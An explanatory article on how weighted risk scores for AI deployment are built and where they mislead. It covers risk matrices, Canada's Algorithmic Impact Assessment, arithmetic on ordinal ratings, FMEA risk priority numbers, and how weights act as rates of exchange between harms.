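# Weighted scoring of AI deployment risk: weights, threshold bands and rare severe failures

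## How a weighted risk score for an AI system is built

A weighted risk score is a single number that represents how risky a system is. To produce one, people rate the system on several criteria, give some ratings more weight than others, and combine them into a total. Organisations use these scores when deciding whether to deploy an AI system and on what conditions. They match the total to one of a few ranges with labels such as low, medium and high. The label determines what has to happen before launch, which may be very little or may include an expert review and permission from the head of the organisation.

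Safety engineers and auditors were scoring hazards this way decades before language models existed, and governments have since applied the technique to AI. Canada's federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire before they automate decisions about people, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows risk scores and matrices.

### Risk, loss and rating scales

Risk here means the possibility of harm, and assessors usually split it in two. Likelihood is the probability that a particular harm happens within some stretch of time or number of uses. Severity is how bad that harm would be. An organisation that knows both as real quantities can work out an expected loss, which is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability (p) times its harm (h):

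expected loss = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Take an invented insurer that wants an AI assistant to draft letters to claimants. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that badly worded letters cost the insurer $20,000 in refunds, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the assistant leaks medical files at a cost of $30 million. The expected loss is $2,000 plus $30,000, or $32,000 a year. Nearly all of it comes from an event that the insurer will probably never see. Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from outcomes like the leak, with low probability and very large harm. (The name refers to the long thin end of a probability graph.)

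Few organisations have figures like these for a new AI system. They have opinions instead, such as that a leak is "unlikely" or that the harm would be "major". Scoring starts when someone assigns numbers to these words, say from 1 for "rare" to 5 for "almost certain". The numbers form an ordinal scale, which means they show only order, so the gap between 1 and 2 need not equal the gap between 4 and 5. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, since the winner may be a minute ahead of the runner-up while fourth and fifth finish almost together.

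Assessors also distinguish inherent risk, the risk before safeguards are considered, from residual risk, the risk that remains with them in place. The insurer's assistant reads medical files, so its inherent risk may be high, but its residual risk may be modest if a clerk checks every letter and the files never leave the building. Anyone comparing the scores of two systems needs to know which kind of risk each score measures.

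### The general recipe

Nearly every scoring scheme comes out of the same six steps.

1. Someone chooses the criteria. The insurer might settle on the harm a wrong letter could do, the sensitivity of the data, and how far the assistant acts without a human check.
2. For each criterion, someone defines the rating levels, ideally in words that two people would apply alike. "Contains health records" does this better than "quite sensitive".
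3. Each level gets a number. One to five is the habit, but nothing compels equal steps, and a designer may well give a "yes" 4 points and a "no" none.
4. A formula combines the numbers into a total, and the formula contains the weights. A weight is the number that fixes how much of one criterion trades for how much of another in the total.
5. The designers cut the range of possible totals into bands. A band is a range of scores that receives one label and one set of required actions, and a cut-off is the score at which one band ends and the next begins.
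6. Each band gets its duties, such as a review, a public notice or a signature.

Every step involves a judgement, and the final label doesn't show what those judgements were. Two insurers could give the same assistant the same ratings on every criterion and still place it in different bands, because their scores use different weights or cut-offs.

### Three formulas

The best-known way to combine ratings is the risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk rating to each pairing of a likelihood category with a severity category. In the usual 5×5 version the rating is a product:

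R = L × S

where L is the likelihood rating and S the severity rating, each a whole number from 1 to 5.

| Likelihood ↓ / Severity → | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Moderate | 4 Major | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Almost certain | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 Likely | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 Possible | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 Unlikely | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 Rare | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

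If the insurer's staff think badly worded letters are possible (3) and the harm minor (2), they multiply the two and the cell holds a 6. A designer might call 1 to 4 low, 5 to 9 medium, 10 to 16 high and 20 to 25 extreme, which would make the letters a medium risk. Some organisations skip the multiplication and write a colour or label straight into each cell, as in the table used by the Australian government's AI assessment tool.

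A matrix has room for only two criteria. Designers who want more usually turn to the weighted sum:

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the rating on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights often add up to 1, which keeps the total on the same scale as the ratings. Suppose the insurer rates the harm of a wrong letter at 2, the sensitivity of the data at 5 and the assistant's freedom from human checks at 3, and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 3.1.

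In a weighted product the weights become exponents, and the designer multiplies instead of adding:

P = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × rₙ^wₙ

The same ratings and weights now give 2^0.5 × 5^0.3 × 3^0.2, or about 2.86. The two formulas respond differently to a change in a rating. In the sum, one more level of data sensitivity adds 0.3 to the total wherever on the scale it comes. In the product the ratio counts: doubling the data rating multiplies the total by 2^0.3, about 1.23, whether the rating went from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4. (A rating of 0 would wipe out the entire product, so designers who use this formula start their scales at 1.) Taking logarithms turns the product back into a weighted sum, this time of the logarithms of the ratings:

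log P = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + … + wₙ log rₙ

The 5×5 matrix is itself a weighted product, with two criteria and both exponents equal to 1.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal tool scores risk as a weighted sum with one extra rule. It is easy to follow from start to finish because the government publishes the scoring rules and departments publish their completed forms. The tool supports the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs systems that make or assist administrative decisions about clients, such as rulings on benefit claims. All new systems of this kind have had to comply with the directive since April 2020.

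The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central agency that maintains the tool and oversees compliance, sets out the current rules in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page dated May 28, 2026. A department fills in the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what it built. It then publishes the final results. After that, it must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page gave 35 minutes as the minimum time for completing the questionnaire in an earlier version of the tool.

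The criteria are 65 risk questions in six areas. The points from all the questions add up to what the Secretariat calls the raw impact score.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| All areas | 65 | 169 | 100% |

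The Project questions cover the reasons for automating and warning signs such as a risk that someone will exploit the system. The department also answers System questions about who developed and configured the software, and Algorithm questions about whether anyone can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning in use. The single Decision question records the line of business. The Impact questions cover how the decision can affect the environment and people's rights, health, privacy and income. The Data questions cover personal information, security classification and bias.

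Many questions in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment have yes-or-no answers. Others have four levels, as in the wording prepared for the 2025 update in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The effect on people's rights can be rated "little to no impact", moderate, high or very high, and the effects of a decision can be rated reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible.

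Nobody filling in the form ever sees a list of weights for the six areas, but the weights are there, in the maximums. To see why, let f be the fraction of an area's available points that a project collects, so that f = 0 means none of them and f = 1 means all. Before any deduction, the project's score as a percentage of 169 is then

13.0 f(Project) + 10.1 f(System) + 8.9 f(Algorithm) + 4.7 f(Decision) + 30.8 f(Impact) + 32.5 f(Data)

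This is the same weighted sum, with w replaced by each area's maximum divided by 169. Collecting half of the Data points adds about 16 percentage points to a project's score, while collecting half of the Algorithm points adds a little over 4.

The individual questions within each area also carry weights. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes the whole assessment as a set of "weighted questions". According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others.

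#### Mitigation and the 15% deduction

A separate set of 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, covers safeguards. Four of them, worth 10 points, are about whom the department consulted. The other 37, worth 67, cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness (audit trails, reasons for decisions, and a way for clients to challenge the result).

These points do not come off the raw score one by one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat applies a single test, which produces the "current score":

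- if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score;
- if the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, the current score is the raw impact score less 15%.

A department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to earn the deduction, because the threshold is 80 per cent, or 61.6 points. The raw impact score is an attempt to measure inherent risk, and the current score is a rough attempt to measure residual risk.

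#### Levels and duties

The current score, as a percentage, places the project in one of four impact levels: Level I (little to no impact) from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. The percentage decides the level, but each level also has a written description. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, for example, Level IV decisions often have effects that are "irreversible and perpetual".

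An appendix to the directive sets out the duties that apply at each level. The table lists three duties from the 2023 text that become stricter as the level rises.

| Level | Expert peer review | Who may make the final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system, without direct human involvement | None |
| II | At least one expert | The system, without direct human involvement | None |
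| III | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

A department could publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of getting the expert review. Training requirements also rose by level, from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, with a check that staff had completed them. Other duties applied to every project, including consulting the department's lawyers, testing for unintended bias and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

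The government amended the directive and updated its questionnaire on June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV and the number of reviewers at each level. Its main additions were for Level I, the lowest level, where projects would have needed a public notice, some staff training and an assistant deputy minister's approval. Under the May 2026 guidance, the peer review and human involvement required still increase with the level.

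According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the measures a department must take at a given impact level should reduce the project's risks, but carrying them out does not change the level. Only a new assessment with updated information about the project can change it.

#### Unknown answers

Departments will not always know the answer to a question, especially early in the design. When they do not, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs them to "select the lowest score option for the question."

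A team that doesn't know the answer to a risk question is to choose the lowest-scoring option, which treats the safest possibility as true. For example, if it has no idea how long the effects of a wrong decision would last, it is to answer that they would be brief. On a mitigation question, the lowest option earns the fewest points, so a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no credit. Missing information therefore lowers the raw impact score but also makes the deduction harder to earn.

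One argument for the rule is that the first assessment comes so early that a team might otherwise have to guess at dozens of answers, and the second assessment lets it supply real ones. But the rule is not confined to the first round, and readers of the published results can't tell whether a low answer reflects knowledge or ignorance. The 2025 question wording partly addresses this. When asked whether the training data represent the clients, and whether those data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, a department can choose "Unsure" and must then explain why. It can also choose "Unknown" for the proportion of clients who will be subject to the system. These answers record the uncertainty, but the four-step ratings of harm to rights, health and income have no such option.

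#### A published assessment

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that runs the federal payroll, has a large backlog of pay cases, many left over from a troubled pay system called Phoenix. It built a prototype AI assistant that gathers the facts of a case, compares them with the pay rules and advises the human agent who closes it. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for the prototype used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which predates the 2025 update. The May 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximum scores that fit this version, 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation.

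The assistant's raw impact score was 54. Adding up the published answers gives 31 points from Data, 15 from Impact, 8 from Project and none from the other areas. Five answers about data added 4 points each: the assistant would use personal information, draw on several sources, take input from a connected device, link to other IT systems, and analyse images or video. The department's "moderate" rating for effects on health and well-being added only 2 points. The department justified that rating entirely by the relief that agents would feel at losing dull, repetitive work, so the score counted a benefit to staff as a risk.

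The project scored 38 out of 46 (83%) on mitigation, which qualified it for the 15% deduction. This lowered its raw score of 54 to 45.9, published as a current score of 46. That is 37% of 126, which falls in Level II. The raw score, at 43%, would also have fallen in Level II, so the deduction did not change the project's duties.

Those duties included a review by at least one expert or publication in a journal, an analysis of effects on different groups of people, a plain-language notice, documentation for staff, and an explanation to any client who was denied a benefit. The project needed no special approval. The assistant could have decided cases by itself under the Level II rules, but the department planned to have an agent decide every case.

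A raw score is hard to interpret without the version number of the assessment that produced it. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorted old employment insurance claims, completed under version 0.9.1, show a raw score of 27 and Level II. The department's results for a similar model, assessed later under version 0.10.0, show a higher raw score, 30, but a lower level, Level I. Neither project earned a deduction. The level probably fell because the government had added questions in April 2023, which made each point a smaller share of the maximum score. Level II required an expert review and a public notice, neither of which Level I required under the rules of the time.

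The 2025 update changed the scale again, raising the maximum risk score from 126 points to 169. The System area, which had been a single question worth no points, became worth 17.

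## Whether ranked categories can be added or multiplied

Weighted sums, weighted products and 5×5 matrices all use arithmetic on the numbers assigned to levels, but those numbers usually come from ordinal scales, which show only order. Whether such numbers can validly be added or multiplied is an old question from psychology.

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of argument, the members were still divided. One of them maintained that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding two sensations means. The committee's test case was a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens (1946) offered a way to resolve the dispute in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He argued that there are several kinds of measurement,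 and that the kind determines which calculations make sense.

### Four scales and a test

Stevens sorted scales by what their numbers record. Each scale in the table also records everything that the scales above it do.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Relabellings that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any, if different things keep different labels | Football players' numbers |
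| Ordinal | Which is greater | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Which differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Which ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight |

The third column supplies the test for scores: a conclusion is meaningful only if it stays true under every relabelling the scale allows. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to record a length, and Stevens wanted researchers to use only statistics that do not depend on such a choice. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" fails the test because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise from 50 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and 68 isn't twice 50.

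Suppose an assessor has rated two AI systems from 1 to 5 on two equally weighted criteria, such as the harm an error could do and the sensitivity of the data. System A scores 5 for harm and 1 for sensitivity, while system B scores 3 and 4. An ordinal scale allows any labels that keep the order. The last row of the table uses a deliberately odd set of labels from Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), an article on risk matrices in aviation.

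| Labels for the five levels | Total for A | Total for B | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 7 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 17 | 12 | A |
| 0, 5, 37, 40, 103 | 103 | 77 | A |

Nobody has changed a rating or learned anything new about either system, yet the ranking reverses. It doesn't take much algebra to see when this happens. Write v₁ to v₅ for the labels. A has the higher total whenever v₅ + v₁ > v₃ + v₄, or equivalently

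v₅ − v₄ > v₃ − v₁

So A is ahead only if the step from level 4 to level 5 is larger than the first two steps combined. Mildly uneven steps would leave B ahead, so a comparison can hold even when the steps are unequal, though critics of scoring sometimes write as if any unevenness ruined every comparison.

If one system rates at least as high as another on every criterion, and higher on at least one, no relabelling can put it behind. This becomes much less common as the number of criteria grows. If all five levels are equally likely and the criteria are independent, order alone settles 68% of comparisons between two systems with two criteria, counting exact ties as settled. The share falls to 42% with three criteria and 9% with six. In the other 91% of comparisons with six criteria, each system is worse on at least one criterion, and the result depends on the numbers chosen for the levels.

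### Multiplying ranks when each step is tenfold

The matrix formula R = L × S multiplies the level numbers assigned to likelihood and severity. It therefore doesn't calculate expected loss, which is also a product but uses the probability and the amount of harm themselves.

Suppose the likelihood levels stand for yearly probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on up to 1 in 10, and the severity levels for losses of $1,000, $10,000 and so on up to $10 million. Each level is then ten times the one below, and

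expected loss = 10^(L − 6) × $10^(S + 2) = $10^(L + S − 4)

The level numbers are exponents, so they add when the quantities they stand for are multiplied. Expected loss therefore depends on the sum of the levels, not their product.

| Likelihood | Severity | Product | Sum | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | $100 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | $10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | $100 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | $10 |
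| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | $1 |

The hazard in the top row has ten times the expected loss of the one below it but a lower score. On a 5×5 grid with tenfold steps, this is the only such reversal, apart from its mirror images with likelihood and severity swapped. Longer scales allow worse reversals. With ten levels each, a hazard at (1, 10) scores 10 and a hazard at (3, 4) scores 12, although the first has 10,000 times the expected loss. Among pairs of levels with the same sum, and therefore the same expected loss, the product is largest when the two levels are equal, so multiplying gives lower scores to hazards that are rare and severe, as well as to those that are frequent and minor.

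*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) compares two oil leaks. A car leaks half a litre every week, which rates 2 for impact and 3 for frequency. A plane leaks 100 litres every six months, which rates 4 and 1. Multiplying the ratings gives the car 6 and the plane 4, although the plane loses 200 litres a year and the car loses 26 (Krisper mistakenly gives about 100 for the car). Adding the ratings gives both vehicles 5, which removes the reversal but still scores the leaks as equal when one is almost eight times the other.

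### The fuel leaks

Adding ranks can't correct every error, because some arise when risks are sorted into categories, before any arithmetic. The best-known example comes from the risk analyst Tony Cox, whose *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells one of Cox's cases with the figures worked out. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard, both arguably count as "frequent". A one-ounce spill is "negligible", which makes the first leak a medium risk, while a 10-pound spill is "marginal" or even "critical", which makes the second a high risk. Over a week, the leak rated medium spills 52.5 pounds of fuel, and the leak rated high spills 10.

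The military standard doesn't add or multiply anything. Its designers wrote a label into each cell of a table. The table passes Stevens's test because a user could rename the levels with any symbols and get the same answers. But one category holds both a leak that happens once a week and a leak that happens 840 times a week, a problem Cox calls range compression. Cox's conditions for colouring a matrix keep the lowest and highest labels apart, but Krisper notes that they can't make a matrix fully consistent. A trustworthy rating therefore has to respect the order of the levels, but doing so isn't enough to make a rating trustworthy.

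### The risk priority number

Engineers have multiplied ranks on a large scale for decades in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure in which a team lists the ways a part or process can fail and rates each one. The team rates severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) from 1 to 10, with a high detection rating for failures that are hard to catch. The product is the risk priority number, or RPN:

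RPN = S × O × D

The team then usually deals with the highest numbers first. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective", partly because it treats ordinal ranks as quantities.

*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) lists problems with the risk priority number (RPN), the product of three ratings from 1 to 10. The RPN scale runs from 1 to 1,000, but 88% of the whole numbers in that range can never occur. The largest value is 1,000 and the next largest is 900. Some values, such as 60, 72 and 120, each arise from 24 different combinations of ratings. A one-point change in severity changes the RPN by 64 if the other two ratings are both 8, but by 1 if they are both 1.

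Carmakers and their suppliers eventually gave up the RPN. An earlier edition of SAE International's FMEA standard had already played down the use of an RPN threshold to decide when to act. In June 2019 the American and German automotive industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that, according to AIAG (2019), replaces the RPN with "Action Priority" tables. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) then introduced the same method. A team still rates severity, occurrence and detection, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the ratings. The software company PTC says severity matters most in this method, followed by occurrence and then detection.

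In slides on the new handbook, AIAG and VDA (2019) objected to the RPN on practical grounds, because it weights all three factors equally and gives many different combinations the same score of 80. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 4 scores 80, and so does one with severity 2, occurrence 10 and detection 4, though the first might kill someone. The lookup table separates the two. It also avoids multiplying ranks, since it needs only the names of the levels, but someone still has to decide how each combination should be rated.

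### A multiplied score for AI hazards

The chip maker NVIDIA uses a similar product for AI. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a process with two stages. A preliminary assessment rates a model from 1 to 5 on its use case, its capabilities and its autonomy, and keeps the highest of the three ratings. Taking the highest uses only order, though it does assume that a 4 for autonomy is as bad as a 4 for use case. The detailed assessment then scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

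risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency takes whole-number values from 1 ("very low probability") to 4 ("high probability"). The other four components take the values 0.5, 1 or 2. The severity term consists of duration and speed of onset, so it does not account for the number of people harmed.

A hazard with a very low probability whose effects would be permanent, instantaneous, latent and random scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A hazard with a high probability and the middle level on everything else scores 4 × 2 × 2, also 16. The tie depends on the numbers used to label the levels. If the frequency levels were 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the likely hazard would score 4,000 and the unlikely one 16. If the frequency levels were unchanged but the top level of the other components were worth 4 rather than 2, the unlikely hazard would score 64 and the likely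 one 16. Simkin and colleagues give no reason for preferring one set of labels to another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, likewise found it unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the score for each component.

### The argument and the replies

The case against ordinal arithmetic has three premises:

1. The rating procedure establishes only the order of the levels.
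2. A conclusion from ordinal ratings is warranted only if it survives every relabelling that keeps the order.
3. Comparisons of totals and products often do not survive.

The ratings alone therefore do not justify those comparisons. The worked examples prove premise 3, so defenders of scoring have to argue either that their ratings contain more information than rank order or that a score can be useful even if it fails the test.

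#### "The levels are logarithms"

If each level stands for a fixed multiple of the one below, the level numbers are logarithms of real quantities, and adding them is the same as multiplying the quantities. This is a good reason to add levels, and some standards rely on it. According to Ciani and colleagues, the 2018 edition of the international FMEA standard, IEC 60812, includes an alternative RPN, S + O + D, for when engineers can quantify the three factors on logarithmic scales. The car safety standard ISO 26262 works in a similar way. As Krisper describes it, engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, and sums of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to safety levels A, B, C and D, with D the strictest.

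For this to work, the levels must correspond to quantities that someone could in principle measure and that combine by multiplication, as probability and harm do. The ratio between adjacent levels must also be constant within each scale, and the same across scales unless weights correct for the difference. The exposure scale in ISO 26262 meets these conditions only loosely. Its levels run from situations that most drivers meet less than once a year, through "a few times a year" and once a month or more, to almost every drive. Going from a few times a year to once a month is perhaps a fourfold step, while going from once a month to almost every drive could be fiftyfold. The difference matters because, according to Krisper, dropping from level D to level C halves the development effort.

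Even on a perfect logarithmic scale, the width of the levels can cause sums to rank hazards in the wrong order. If every level covers a tenfold range, a cell covers nearly a hundredfold range of expected loss, so a hazard can have almost ten times the expected loss of another whose sum is one point higher. The logarithmic argument also doesn't justify adding levels for criteria like data sensitivity or freedom from human checks, because nobody has said what quantity those levels are logarithms of.

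#### "Raters treat the steps as equal"

A defender can also say that raters understand the scale as evenly spaced, even if it is formally only ordinal. Stevens had some sympathy for this view. He thought that ordinal ratings strictly should not be averaged, but he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. He added that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ratings are unequal.

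The reply holds only if the step from 1 to 2 represents the same increase in risk as the step from 4 to 5, for every rater and on every criterion (unless weights adjust for the differences). An organisation could check this by asking its raters to compare the steps. Its own written definitions would often contradict their answers, because frequency and injury scales commonly go up by multiples.

Multiplying scores requires a scale with a true zero, so that a severity of 4 is twice a severity of 2. Evenly spaced categories give only an interval scale, on which adding a constant to every label loses no information but can change how products rank. For example, hazards at (1, 5) and (2, 3) have products of 5 and 6. Adding 10 to every label changes the products to 11 × 15 = 165 and 12 × 13 = 156, which reverses their order, while the sums keep theirs.

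Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of uneven steps between levels because they have only one step. Many questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment are of this kind, so the only dispute about them is how many points a "yes" should get, which is a question about weights. The problem still applies to the assessment's four-level ratings of harm to rights, health and income.

#### "It is only for rough sorting"

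Relabelling the categories can reverse the relative level of two risks, which matters even to people who don't need precise scores. Many practitioners would accept all of this without concern, because they want to separate the alarming from the trivial and don't treat the decimals as precise. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Risk Matrices*, calls the matrix a "broad-brush technique" that can pick out high-consequence issues for closer study but should not be the only technique for examining them. Simkin and colleagues also disclaim precision, writing that the exact size of an individual risk offers little insight and that its relative level across models and types of risk matters far more.

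Rough sorting works if, in most of the important comparisons, one hazard is both likelier and worse. Cox found that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together, and "worse than useless" when one falls as the other rises. The relabelling test helps to explain this. If the severe hazards are the rare ones, then in nearly every pair one hazard is likelier and the other is worse, so the ranks alone almost never show which risk is greater. Cox thought this pattern might be common in practice. One example is an AI assistant that makes small mistakes every day and might one day leak a database.

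The most careful recent defence of using risk priority numbers (RPNs) as rough guides comes from radiotherapy. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) used RPNs to compare three ways of checking proton therapy treatments across 44 possible failures. They concede that arithmetic on ordinal ratings is not strictly valid, but argue that the RPN can stand in for an underlying risk that rises with it, provided that teams score consistently, measure every method against the same baseline, and draw conclusions from broad patterns rather than single failures. Checks using the machine's log files cut the total score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and a second dose calculation by 8.5%.

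If a check lowers some ratings and raises none, the score falls under any labels that keep the levels in order, but the size of the fall depends on the labels. Cutting a detection rating from 8 to 4 halves the RPN, but if each level had twice the value of the one below, the same cut would remove 94% of it. The ranking of the methods can change too. Suppose one method lowers the detection rating of one failure from 10 to 8, another lowers the rating of a second failure from 5 to 2, and both failures have the same severity and occurrence. The second method achieves more with the usual labels, but the first achieves more with doubling labels. A gap as wide as that between 40.3% and 8.5% may well remain under any spacing the experts would accept. The gap between 40.3% and 34.7% is less likely to, and rescoring the failures with a few other sets of labels would be an easy way to check.

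Designers who want only rough sorting can do it without arithmetic. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failures without converting the levels into artificial numbers. Among AI methods, *AI Harmonics* (2025) uses only the order of severity levels, because the distance between a psychological harm and a financial one may have no meaningful size. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) looks up each pairing of severity and likelihood in a table and reports the highest risk level found anywhere in the assessment. That maximum does not depend on how far apart the levels are, but it is the same whether a system has one severe problem or twenty.

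## What a weight means and where weights come from

Even if the levels on every criterion recorded real quantities that could be added, the total would still depend on the weights. Most people who set weights think of them as statements of importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a method called budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 tokens among the criteria, giving more to the ones that matter more. But "privacy matters more than cost" doesn't specify how much privacy is being compared with how much cost. In a weighted sum, the weights determine how much of one offsets a given amount of the other, whether or not anybody intended that.

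### Weights as rates of exchange

For criteria that come in measurable amounts, the weighted sum is

S = w₁x₁/R₁ + w₂x₂/R₂ + … + wₙxₙ/Rₙ

Each x is an amount of harm, counted from zero, and each R is the criterion's range, here the largest amount that its scale covers. Dividing by R turns every amount into a fraction between 0 and 1. (The fractions f in the formula for Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment do the same job.)

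One more unit of the first criterion adds w₁/R₁ to the total, and one more unit of the second adds w₂/R₂. One unit of the first therefore has the same effect as

(w₁/R₁) ÷ (w₂/R₂) = w₁R₂ / w₂R₁

units of the second. So a weight, together with the ranges, fixes how much of one harm counts as equal to a given amount of another.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between AI systems for sorting emergency patients. It scores each system on the deaths a bad failure could cause, from 0 to 10, and on the financial loss, from 0 to $100 million, with a weight of 0.5 on each. One death adds 0.05 to the score and $1 million adds 0.005. The hospital has therefore priced a death at $10 million, although its staff may never have discussed a price.

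### When the range changes

The hospital now learns that one of the systems runs on a national network, where a single fault could reach every emergency department at once. It raises the top of the scale for deaths from 10 to 10,000 and leaves the weight at 0.5 because deaths are as important as before, but this change makes each death count a thousandth as much in the score.

| Top of the deaths scale | Weight on deaths | Weight on loss | Points per death | Loss that equals one death |
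|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | $10 million |

For each death to count as much as before, the hospital would have to put 99.9% of the weight on deaths. Few committees that set weights by allocating tokens would choose that figure. An organisation that lengthens its severity scale to take catastrophes seriously can therefore end up almost ignoring smaller accidents.

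On a scale from 1 to 5, the meaning of a weight can change unnoticed, because the wording of the levels defines the range. If someone changes level 5 from "several deaths" to "thousands of deaths" and respaces the levels below it, the weight means something different even though no number on the form has changed.

Ranges can also shrink. Analysts often stretch each scale so that the worst option under consideration gets 0 and the best gets 10. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The last two columns of the table show the totals with those weights and with weights that Monat corrected for the ranges. Higher totals are better here.

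| Car | Price | Miles per gallon | Performance | Style | Original weights | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 7.0 | 1.8 |

(Monat misprints the Accord's first total as 0.3.) The Cavalier wins easily under the original weights because it is $200 cheaper. The buyer presumably chose a price weight of 0.7 with the whole car market in mind, but the stretched scale applies it to a price difference of little more than 1%. Monat's correction cuts the weight to about 0.18.

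### Swing weighting

Decision analysts have long known about this problem. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote a standard 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives, wanted weights to come from tradeoffs between stated amounts, such as the extra financial loss the hospital would accept to prevent one more death. Swing weighting, which Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards helped to establish, is a quicker way to get the same information.

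To set weights for a risk score this way, the assessor imagines a system with every criterion at its safest level and asks which single move from safest to worst would be the most serious. That move, or swing, gets 100 points. The assessor gives each of the other swings points relative to it, and divides all the points by their sum. The insurer from earlier might give 100 points to the swing from public data to medical files, 40 to the swing from a harmless error to a wrongly refused claim, and 10 to the swing from a clerk checking every letter to no checks. The weights come to about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. If the assistant later loses its access to medical files and the insurer ends the data scale at names and addresses, the 100 no longer applies and someone has to compare the swings again.

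The exercise can also show that a sum is the wrong formula. Removing the clerk does little damage when the data are public and errors are harmless, but a great deal when errors are serious. No single weight on human checks is right in both cases, because the lack of a check makes other harms more likely rather than adding a separate harm.

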